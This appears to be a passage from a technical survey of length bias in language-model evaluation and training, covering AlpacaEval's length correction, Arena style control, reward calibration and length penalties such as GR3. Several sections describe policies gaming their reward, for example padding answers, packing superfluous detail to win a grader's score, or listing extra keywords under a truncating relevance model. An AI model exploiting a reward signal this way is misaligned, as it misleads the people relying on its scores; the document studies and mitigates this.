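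This may explain an odd result in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), which studies a training method in which a model repeatedly learns from ratings of its own answers. The study used GPT-4o as the judge and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as one of two baselines. The original Llama 3.1 8B's answers averaged 2,237 characters, and the length correction lowered its win rate from 62.2% to 49.6%. After ordinary DPO training, the answers averaged 2,173 characters, and the correction raised the win rate from 54.1% to 66.4%. The correction reversed the ranking of the two models even though their answers had nearly the same average length, probably because their length coefficients had opposite signs.

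The correction is also hard to interpret when a model's answers are almost always longer than the baseline's, because the regression then has few answers of similar length to learn from. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) tested small open models with AlpacaEval's official judge and baseline. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a raw win rate of 16.65% but an LC win rate of only 4.81%, below the 5.9% that Alpaca 7B, a much older model, had on the original leaderboard. Qwen probably scored this low because it rarely wrote answers as short as the baseline's and the regression extrapolated badly, not because its answers were worse than Alpaca's at equal length.

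Tsai and colleagues' runs with Mistral 7B had the opposite result. Over three rounds of training, the average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. The final model's raw win rate against the GPT-4o baseline was 18.5% and its LC win rate was 18.4%, so the correction barely lowered its score even though its answers had become more than five times as long.

A higher LC win rate therefore isn't evidence that answers have stayed short or that any added text is useful. The Llama model's LC win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% during the same kind of training, while its answers became 69% longer. Tsai and colleagues say this is consistent with the answers being more informative but doesn't establish that they are. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise interprets a higher LC win rate as better performance, as scored by the judge, after an adjustment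 for length, and not as direct evidence of shorter answers.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

Nobody can now add a comparable score to the original leaderboard through OpenAI's standard service. The same GPT-4 Turbo model served as both judge and baseline, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives its shutdown date as March 26, 2026. OpenAI later listed the model again with a date in October, but a user replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it was already unavailable. Researchers can still compare new models with the text of the baseline's 805 answers, but they need a different judge.

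The benchmark remains common in research on preference training, mostly with small open models. *LSC-DPO* (2026), for example, uses the LC win rate to compare variants of DPO. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results from the old GPT-4 Turbo judge alongside scores published in 2024. Its table shows how the correction can change a conclusion. Ordinary DPO beat the paper's new method by 47.5% to 44.8% on the raw win rate, but the new method, whose answers were about 9% shorter, led by 49.0% to 48.2% on the LC win rate.

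Other researchers keep the 805 instructions and change almost everything else. Tsai and colleagues replaced both the judge and the baseline. The same answers from their trained Llama model, scored by the same judge, had an LC win rate of 45.3% against GPT-4o and 70.2% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They warn that neither figure can be compared with the public leaderboard, and that the 0.98 correlation with Arena applies only to the original judge and baseline.

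*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares each trained model with its own untrained version, uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and reports only the raw win rate. It instructs the judge not to prefer an answer merely for being longer, but a similar instruction made almost no difference in Yin and colleagues' tests. Two papers' "AlpacaEval 2" win rates can therefore measure quite different things.

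Changing the judge seems to affect the scores more than the ranking. When Dubois and colleagues checked this, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large ranked five models in the same order. But Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% when it judged itself.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found similar agreement with newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared answers from ten models with the old baseline answers. On the raw win rate, any two judges disagreed about the order of only about one to three of the 45 pairs of models.

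Ayyagari then used two methods to check whether length affected some of these orderings. The first kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. The second fitted a simple logistic regression for each model and evaluated it at zero difference in length. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers than the larger Qwen3-235B and beat it with every judge, both before and after each adjustment. All three judges also preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter, but Gemini and Claude Sonnet put Claude Opus ahead on the prompts with similar lengths.

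The two adjustments can also disagree. With Claude Haiku as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the prompts with similar lengths, but the regression put Flash ahead by 86.3% to 85.4%. When two models are this close, the choice of adjustment may decide which appears better.

The standard errors that AlpacaEval prints can make such small differences look more certain than they are. In Tsai et al.'s evaluations, the standard error was up to 1.9 points for the raw win rate and at most 0.26 points for the LC win rate. They don't use the LC standard error to compare models because, they explain, it measures only how precisely the regression fits and leaves out the uncertainty from testing on a limited set of instructions. He et al., by contrast, count a rise from 7.45% to 7.55% as one of their method's two improvements in LC win rate. That difference could easily be chance,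 especially because they chose the best of several versions by the same score.

Using fewer instructions makes the problem worse. *PLC-DPO* (2026) evaluates models on only the first 200 instructions to save money. All else being equal, this roughly doubles the sampling error, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of instructions.

OpenAI also plans to shut down the replacement judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, on January 14, 2027. After that, researchers who want to compare a new model with older ones scored by either judge will have to evaluate the older models again.

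## Other statistical corrections for length and style

AlpacaEval's regression adjusts a single benchmark for answer length alone. Other researchers have applied the same idea to human votes and to formatting, changed which answers the judge compares, or corrected the reward model. A leaderboard needs only one corrected score per model, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning need one for every answer, which only some of these methods can provide.

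### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, set out to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high on the site and Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the result, a method called style control. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry regression that turns votes into ratings:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

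Each β is a model's rating. The z values measure how much the two answers differ in length, headings, bold type and lists, and the c values weight those differences. The regression estimates the ratings and weights together from the human votes. The leaderboard then ranks models by β alone, as if the two answers in each pair had the same style.

Each z starts as a relative difference:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

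LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. A 40-token answer compared with a 20-token one gets 20/60, or 0.33, while a 520-token answer compared with a 500-token one gets 20/1,020, or 0.02. AlpacaEval's formula would treat these two gaps as equal. LMSYS then normalizes the values so that the weights are comparable.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two models have equal ratings, one unit of the normalized length difference gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, and one unit of the list difference gives the answer with more lists a 51% chance. As in the Compar:IA votes, lists looked more important when the regression left out length, and their weight rose to 0.111.

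The table gives some models' overall ranks before and after each adjustment. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

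The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, even though length has the larger weight. A feature with a small weight can change a model's ranking substantially if the model uses it much more or less than other models do.

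Style control estimates one length coefficient from all the votes, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model. The pattern in one model's answers therefore can't reverse the direction of its correction, as may have happened with Tsai and colleagues' Llama models. But a shared coefficient can be wrong for particular kinds of question if voters prefer detailed answers to some and brief answers to others.

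LMSYS acknowledges a more basic weakness in that response lengths were not assigned at random. A chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get the answer right. The regression may therefore attribute some of the reasoning's effect on votes to length. LMSYS planned randomized trials to separate the two effects.

Arena-Hard, a benchmark from the same group, offers the same kind of adjustment for a language-model judge's verdicts. The formula is the same, but the weights reflect the judge's preferences instead of those of human voters.

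### Arena's current practice

In April 2025, Arena tried adding the number of emoji and the tone of each answer to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. With these features included, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral tone, rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. The preference for positive answers looks like a preference for style over substance, but Arena suggests that the preference for negative ones probably comes from users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. For those users a harsh tone is part of a good answer, so a regression that treats tone only as style removes credit that the model earned.

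Arena, formerly LMArena, still uses style control. It publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the adjustment, so anyone can check how much a model's rank depends on it. It has also published the code behind its leaderboards, including the extension for style.

Arena doesn't use the same setting for every leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard switched to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings by default in August 2025 because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. One would expect this problem when weights estimated on one kind of question are applied to another.

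In May 2026, Arena added two more features to the regression because it had begun turning some one-on-one chats into comparisons between two models partway through. When voting on these comparisons, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The regression now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings, as it does for length.

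### Comparing answers of similar length

Matching has the judge compare answers of similar length, so there is no need to estimate afterwards what length contributed. Hu and colleagues, who split perceived quality into desirability and information mass, proposed a version of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca that works this way. For each instruction, it has several baseline answers, each from a different length range. The judge compares the evaluated model's answer with the baseline answer from the same range, and the score is an ordinary win rate.

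Suppose the ranges are 200 words wide. The judge then compares a model's 350-word cover letter with a baseline letter of between 200 and 400 words, and a 90-word letter with a baseline letter of fewer than 200.

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to re-examine the effect of DPO training on three sizes of Tulu 2, a family of open models. Training raised the win rate on both AdapAlpaca and AlpacaEval, but by more on AlpacaEval. This suggests that training improved the answers and that their greater length exaggerated the gain on AlpacaEval.

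Matching doesn't assume any particular relationship between length and the judge's preference, which is its main advantage over regression. But answers in the same range can still differ a lot in length. In the example, the lowest range would include answers of 50 and 190 words, a difference large enough to produce the excess preference for length that Mikhailov and colleagues measured.

The baseline answers may also be better in some length ranges than in others. A model that has to write 900 words about the freezing point of water will probably pad its answer, so another model's 900-word answer would be compared with a weak one. A matched comparison also does not penalize a model for choosing a bad length. A user would much prefer "0 °C" to either long answer, but the judge never compares them with a short one.

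Ayyagari's check kept only the prompts with answers of similar length. It needs no extra baseline answers, but it discards data, and few prompts remain if a model nearly always writes longer answers than the baseline.

### Subtracting the average reward at each length

The next method works on the numerical scores of a reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each reward is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus from the average reward of answers with similar lengths, and subtract it:

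corrected reward = reward − average reward at that length

Suppose a 600-character answer has a reward of 2.5 and an 1,800-character answer has a reward of 3.0. Answers of about 600 characters average 1.5, and answers of about 1,800 characters average 2.4. Subtracting these averages gives corrected rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, so the shorter answer scores higher.

The method needs only a set of answers with their lengths and rewards, but it is hard to decide which lengths count as similar. A narrow range may contain too few answers for a reliable average, while a wide one mixes answers with different bonuses. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer local regression, which fits a straight line to the rewards around each length and gives the nearest answers the most weight. The software then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose rewards are far from the line, so that a few odd scores don't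 distort it.

They tested the correction on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's score is its accuracy at identifying the better answer, averaged over four categories including safety and reasoning. Across 33 reward models, local regression raised the score by 3.11 points on average. The largest gain was 9.22 points, and the worst result was a loss of 1.02. Simple averaging within a fixed range did almost as well, with an average gain of 2.93, and subtracting a fixed amount per character raised the score by 2.18.

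Reward models with a strong length bias improved most, while those with little bias hardly changed. Huang and colleagues also had eight reward models rank 184 language models by their AlpacaEval answers, and after calibration the rankings agreed more closely with GPT-4's verdicts and with human preferences. The correction needs no retraining or new labels, and calibrating 300,000 rewards takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

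To see how calibration affects later training, they had language models write five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions. A reward model scored the answers, and they used the calibrated scores to choose the preferred answers for DPO training. They tried four combinations of language model and reward model, and calibration improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in every case. This is encouraging, but the evidence is not very independent because the length-controlled win rate is also designed to remove the effect of length. If both corrections discount useful detail, a model trained with one will look better when scored with the other.

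Calibration assumes that real quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers are better on average, calibration removes credit they deserve, just as AlpacaEval's regression can. The correction also depends on the answers used to estimate it, so the same answer could get a different corrected reward with a different mix of prompts.

### Overcorrection in newer reward models

Developers can also try to remove length bias when they train a reward model. *OffsetBias*, for example, used language models to write training data that counters six kinds of bias, and Huang and colleagues describe reward models with separate outputs for length and quality. But if the training overcorrects, the reward model may start to penalize length.

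Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models for length bias with school mathematics problems, where a solution can get longer and still be correct. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, at an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

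They tested five reward models. DeBERTa, from the OpenAssistant project, is older. The other four, one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from Skywork, are newer, and their developers chose the training data to avoid a preference for verbose answers. The table shows how often each model gave the correct solution a higher reward than the incorrect one, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues developed.

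| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward long answers. It was no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but it usually preferred the correct solution when it was verbose. All four newer models had the opposite bias. The Allen AI model preferred the wrong solution 18.8% of the time when the correct one was concise, and 43.8% of the time when it was verbose. The newer models still chose the verbose correct solution in most pairs, but they preferred a short wrong one considerably more often than they should.

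Some of the penalty may be fair. A small model wrote the verbose versions, and the extra explanation could be confusing or contain new mistakes even if the final answer was correct. It's also unclear whether the choice of training data caused the penalty, because the study had no versions of these reward models trained on ordinary data.

The penalty may also be specific to padded mathematics. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark with a wide range of prompts, the same four models tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, though useful detail could explain some of this tendency. A reward model can apparently penalize long solutions in mathematics and favour long answers elsewhere, and a single overall figure for length bias would hide both effects.

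### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues' correction changes the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the reward. They average the activations for the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that separates verbose from concise text. For each new answer with activations h, the software removes the part that lies along this direction:

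corrected h = h − (p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the activations lie in the verbose direction. If the last layer calculates the reward as a weighted sum w · h, the correction subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from the reward. This lowers the reward for verbose answers if the model has been rewarding verbosity (w · p > 0) and raises it if the model has been penalizing verbosity (w · p < 0), so the same procedure can correct a bias in either direction.

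The correction helped both kinds of model in the mathematics test. It closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models, but Skywork's Llama model improved by only 2.1 points on verbose solutions. DeBERTa's two rates became almost equal, at slightly below chance, which suggests that its earlier success with verbose solutions came from their length and not from skill in mathematics.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. On that benchmark, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen AI model. Fein and colleagues expected a rise because the correction is meant to undo a penalty on long answers. But the Allen AI model already tended to reward longer answers on this benchmark, so a developer worried about padding in ordinary chat might consider the change harmful.

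### Correcting a single answer

The table compares what each method needs and what it corrects.

| Method | Inputs | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's regression | Judge's probabilities and answer lengths | A model's win rate |
| Style control | Votes, lengths and formatting counts | A model's rating |
| Matching | Baseline answers of several lengths | Each comparison with the baseline |
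| Post-hoc calibration | Many answers with rewards and lengths | Each answer's reward |
| Removing a length direction | Long and short examples, and access to activations | Each answer's reward |

The two leaderboard regressions can't rank two drafts from the same model. AlpacaEval's corrected prediction depends on the model and the instruction but not on the particular answer, so both drafts would get the same value. Style control likewise produces one rating per model. A developer could use the estimated length weight to adjust individual verdicts, but that would be a different method, and a good leaderboard correlation wouldn't show that it worked.

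Matching gives a result for each answer, although a draft that is a few words longer may fall into the next length range and be compared with a different opponent. Calibration and the activation method correct each reward directly. Of the two, only calibration works with a closed model, because it doesn't need the model's activations.

Even a correction for each answer can fail when all the candidates answer the same prompt. Fein and colleagues showed this with best-of-64 sampling, in which Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval instruction. They estimated both corrections on 293 instructions and tested them on 512 others. For this test they calculated a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each instruction, so the direction may reflect useful detail as well as filler.

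The figures below are the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across the five reward models, ignoring its sign.

| Correction | All answers pooled | Among answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.10 |
| Post-hoc calibration | 0.037 | 0.12 |
| Removing a length direction | – | 0.04 |

Calibration almost eliminated the correlation across the whole pool but slightly strengthened it among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n selects from. After calibration, four of the five reward models tended to score shorter candidates higher.

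Suppose a reward model gives essays of about 3,000 characters an average reward of 5 and factual answers of about 100 characters an average of 3, but length doesn't affect reward within either group. Across both groups, average reward rises by 2 points over 2,900 characters. If calibration treats that rise as a constant bonus per character, it will subtract about 0.7 points more from a 3,500-character essay than from a 2,500-character one, introducing a bias against longer essays that the reward model didn't have.

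On mathematics problems, by contrast, all five reward models tended after calibration to prefer the longer solutions among the 64 for each problem. This may be because hard problems have longer solutions and lower rewards. In the pooled data, length would then appear to lower rewards, and calibration would compensate by raising the scores of longer solutions.

The effect on quality was small. On AlpacaEval, the answers chosen after removing the length direction had an average length-controlled win rate of 51.1% against those chosen without correction, while those chosen after calibration had 49.7%. For the Allen AI model, both corrections made the choices worse, with win rates of 46.2% and 48.7%.

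In mathematics, where the researchers could check the chosen solutions for correctness, average accuracy was 62.1% with no correction, 61.2% with calibration and 62.8% after removing the length direction. Almost all of the gain from removing the length direction came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models changed by no more than 0.2 points. Before correction, their rewards had almost no correlation with length among these solutions, so the correction had little to remove.

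## Length penalties and length limits

The corrections described so far estimate how much of a score comes from length and then remove it. A length penalty needs no estimate, because the developer decides how much to deduct for extra text and applies that rate to every answer. This is convenient in training, where each answer needs its own score, but the developer can easily set the wrong rate. If it is too low, answers keep growing, and if it is too high, the model learns to leave out things that readers need.

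### Four kinds of penalty

An additive penalty subtracts an amount proportional to length:

score = reward − weight × length

A threshold penalty charges nothing up to a certain length and then more and more beyond it. A hard limit charges one large amount for any answer that exceeds it, even by a word. A multiplicative penalty multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, proposed a multiplicative penalty called GR3, short for Group Relative Reward Rescaling:

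score = reward × 1 / (1 + α × relative length)

The relative length is the answer's length divided by the average length of all the policy's answers to the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a policy writes several answers to the question "What causes the tides?" One is a good explanation that has a reward of 0.8 and is 1.5 times the average length of the answers. Another is just "the Moon", which has a reward of 0.2 and is 0.1 times the average length.

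| Penalty | Good answer | Near-empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Additive, weight 0.5 | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Multiplicative, α = 0.5 | 0.80 / 1.75 = 0.46 | 0.20 / 1.05 = 0.19 |

The additive penalty ranks the near-empty answer first, while the multiplicative one keeps the good answer first. The comparison is slightly unfair because a setting of 0.5 is much harsher in the additive formula. The good answer would also win under the additive penalty with a weight below about 0.43, and the near-empty answer would win under the multiplicative penalty with α above about 2.7. More importantly, the additive penalty subtracts the same amount from good and bad answers of the same length, while the multiplicative penalty removes a fraction of each answer's reward, so an answer with zero reward can't improve its score by being short.

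An early use of the additive penalty was in DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After finding that DPO roughly doubled the length of answers, Park and colleagues (2024) subtracted a multiple of length from the reward that DPO implicitly maximizes. The resulting training rule treats extra length as part of the reason an answer won, so the model learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won and more from pairs in which the shorter one did. Much of the later work applies length penalties in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new answers and can find unexpected ways to avoid them.

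### The shortcut that additive penalties open

Li and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. To compute each answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

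On a hard problem, all four answers in a group might be wrong and earn zero reward. Suppose their relative lengths are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Without a penalty, the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. With an additive weight of 0.1, the scores are −0.04, −0.08, −0.12 and −0.16, which become advantages of about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training now encourages the shortest wrong answer. A much smaller weight, such as 0.001, gives exactly the same advantages because dividing by the standard deviation restores the scale.

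Tuning the weight on a length penalty may not be enough. Li and colleagues tried several weights for an additive penalty, and in every case answers quickly became shorter and the task reward got worse.

If answers are either right or wrong, a developer can avoid this shortcut by applying the length penalty only to correct ones. But a reward model's score has no obvious cut-off between right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues tried several cut-offs, and all of them led to lower rewards than ordinary training and to answers shorter than the original model's. GR3 needs no cut-off because its penalty grows gradually with the reward.

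A multiplicative penalty has a similar problem when every answer is correct. The scores then differ only because of length, so the longer answers get negative advantages however small α is. Li and colleagues therefore leave out groups in which every answer has the maximum reward.

They also describe the multiplicative form as suited to any reward scale, but it fails if rewards can be negative. With α at 0.5, an answer of average length with a reward of −2 scores −1.33, while an equally bad answer three times as long scores −0.80, so the penalty makes the longer answer look better. Their own analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and a developer whose reward model gives negative scores has to convert them before applying the penalty.

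### GR3 in mathematics and code

In mathematics, most of the text is the reasoning before the answer. The table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on AIME 2024, a set of problems from a difficult competition, and MATH500, an easier set.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 13,213 | 92.1% | 3,994 |
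| GRPO without a penalty | 57.1% | 11,079 | 92.1% | 5,006 |
| GRPO with GR3 | 60.1% | 7,923 | 94.0% | 1,764 |

GR3 produced shorter and more accurate solutions than ordinary training on both sets. On two programming benchmarks, it cut length by 32% and 56%, with accuracy less than a point lower on each. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter solutions help the model learn, because less of the training signal goes to steps that contribute little.

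With the penalty strength α set to 1, a smaller version of the model wrote much shorter solutions but improved less. Li and colleagues chose 0.33 by the rule that an answer with the group's highest reward and average length should hardly ever get a negative advantage.

They also tested a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens on the smaller model. Accuracy on AIME was 32.5%, compared with 41.0% after ordinary training, but on MATH500 it fell only from 87.2% to 86.5%. A limit that is generous for an easy problem can cut off necessary work on a hard one. A penalty based on the group's average length avoids this, because hard problems have longer answers on average and so get a larger allowance.

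The effect of a length penalty also depends on the choice of average. An earlier method penalized correct answers based on how many standard deviations their length was above the group's mean. On easy problems, a policy's answers are about equally long, so a few extra tokens can be a whole standard deviation and lead to a large penalty. With one setting of this method, accuracy on MATH500 fell to 60.5%. The trained model wrote a single line of working and gave the wrong answer when asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. On AIME, where lengths vary more, the same model still used more than 10,000 tokens per problem.

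### GR3 with a learned reward model

The mathematics results provide little evidence about length bias, because a program checks the answers without rewarding length. Li and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from Chatbot Arena, with a Skywork reward model scoring the answers. This experiment is a more relevant test, because Fein and colleagues found that several of Skywork's reward models tended to give longer answers higher rewards on ordinary prompts.

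The Arena-Hard scores below have no length correction, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval LC | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, no penalty | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
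| Qwen3-8B, no penalty | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary training at least doubled the length of the answers. With GR3, the larger model's answers stayed about as long as before, and the smaller model's grew by about a fifth. The Arena-Hard scores are the more convincing part of the result, because a judge with an uncorrected length bias would have favoured the longer answers, but GR3's scored just as well at roughly half the length. However, all the scores come from language-model judges, so both kinds of training may have exploited some other bias.

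### Can a relative penalty stop the average from rising?

GR3 compares each answer's length only with the lengths of other answers from the same policy. If every answer doubles in length, the relative lengths and the penalties stay the same, so the formula gives the original length no advantage.

The penalty depends on how long an answer is relative to the current average. With α at 0.5, an answer 10% longer than average needs a reward about 3.3% higher to match an average one. If the judge gives 4% more for that extra length, the longer answer still scores higher after the penalty, whether the average is 200 words or 2,000. The average then rises, and the next round applies the same penalty relative to the new average.

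The growth can't continue indefinitely if the reward has a maximum. A policy that starts with a reward of 0.5 and gains 4% for every 10% of extra length would reach the maximum of 1 once its answers were more than five times as long. Extra length would then add no reward, and the penalty would start to favour shorter answers. So a relative penalty can stop the average length from rising, but only once the reward for extra length is small enough, and by then the answers may already be very long.

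In Li and colleagues' chat experiment, length similarly rose and then fell. They attribute this to the policy first improving its answers and later removing redundancy. But the length penalty was tiny. They set α to 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than in mathematics, so an answer twice the average length lost only about 0.13% of its reward compared with an average one.

The way they scaled the rewards may explain how such a small penalty could matter. They subtracted a reference answer's raw score from each answer's raw score and applied the logistic function to the difference. Going from 1 to 2 points above the reference raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.88, far more than the penalty. Going from 7 to 8 points raises it by only 0.0006, less than the 0.0013 penalty for doubling the length. Once the reward model scores the policy's answers far above the reference, the penalty could therefore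 determine which answers get the highest total reward. If this is the reason, the same α might have almost no effect with a reward that doesn't level off.

By contrast, a penalty in fixed units, such as a set number of points per word, would deduct ten times as much for making a 2,000-word answer 10% longer as for making a 200-word answer 10% longer. Each further 10% increase would therefore be penalized more than the last. But the developer would again have to choose one penalty rate for both easy and hard questions.

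### A hard limit on research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, combined a hard length limit with rewards from a judge. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against ten criteria drawn from a published paper on the same problem. In early experiments, the plans got much longer, as the researchers expected with a rubric-based reward.

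They then limited the plan to 750 words but set no limit on how long the model could think before writing it. The reward was the share of criteria satisfied, minus 1 if the plan was over the limit or lacked the required tags. A 751-word plan that satisfied nine of the ten criteria would score −0.1, less than a 750-word plan that satisfied none. More than 99% of the model's plans met the format even before training.

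Human experts in machine learning then compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal.

| Question | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

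These are some of the best results for training against a judge, because people confirmed that the plans had improved. But the last two rows suggest that the limit only partly solved the problem. The trained model couldn't write longer plans, so it seems to have packed more into the same length. Goel and colleagues noticed that plans from late in training contained more superfluous details, which may have led the grader to score them too highly. The grader also gave the plans rising scores for efficiency in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, whose grades did not count towards the reward, gave them falling scores.

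Claude's scores stopped agreeing with the grader's after about 120 training steps, and Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. Part of their success may therefore come from stopping early. They don't compare final models trained with and without the limit, so it is hard to say how much the limit helped or whether it had any drawbacks.

### Text beyond the scorer's view

A length limit can also hide the growth it is supposed to prevent. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries on a large short-video platform. If someone watches a video about pasta and then types "sauce", the model might rewrite the query as "tomato pasta sauce recipe". Its reward comes from the platform's relevance model, which isn't a language-model judge but can have similar biases. The reward is high if the rewritten query is a better match for videos that people clicked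 on than for videos they ignored.

The software cut every rewrite off at 30 tokens, both in use and when calculating the reward. During a pilot, the rewrites got longer every week and more of them reached the cut-off, while the reward kept rising. Wen and colleagues found two causes. The model had learned to list several things the user might have meant, and the relevance model scored rewrites higher for the extra keywords. The relevance model also received only the first 30 tokens, so it did not penalize rewrites that would have run much longer.

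They responded with a multiplicative penalty that has a factor for each cause:

score = reward × (25 / length)^0.05 × 0.98 if cut off

The first factor applies only above 25 tokens and the second only to rewrites that reach the cut-off. Both are mild, so a rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses about 3% of its reward. To test the penalty, Wen and colleagues trained the model twice on the same week of data and evaluated both versions on the following week.

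| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off | 82% | 38% |
| Average relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Overall reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

A small penalty made a large difference, probably because the longer rewrites had only a small advantage to begin with. The overall reward is weak evidence of better rewrites, since it includes the penalty and the unpenalized model produced more rewrites that the penalty applies to. The relevance score, which excludes the penalty, rose by about 5%.

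Wen and colleagues now check every new version of the model for reward, length, and the share of rewrites that are cut off. Over five months of weekly retraining, they rejected 4 of 20 versions, three of which they caught only because they monitored the form of the output as well as the reward.

### Penalties on hidden reasoning

Some developers penalize long hidden reasoning to save time and money. Because the judge usually doesn't see the reasoning, the penalty can cause problems that don't show up in the judge's score.

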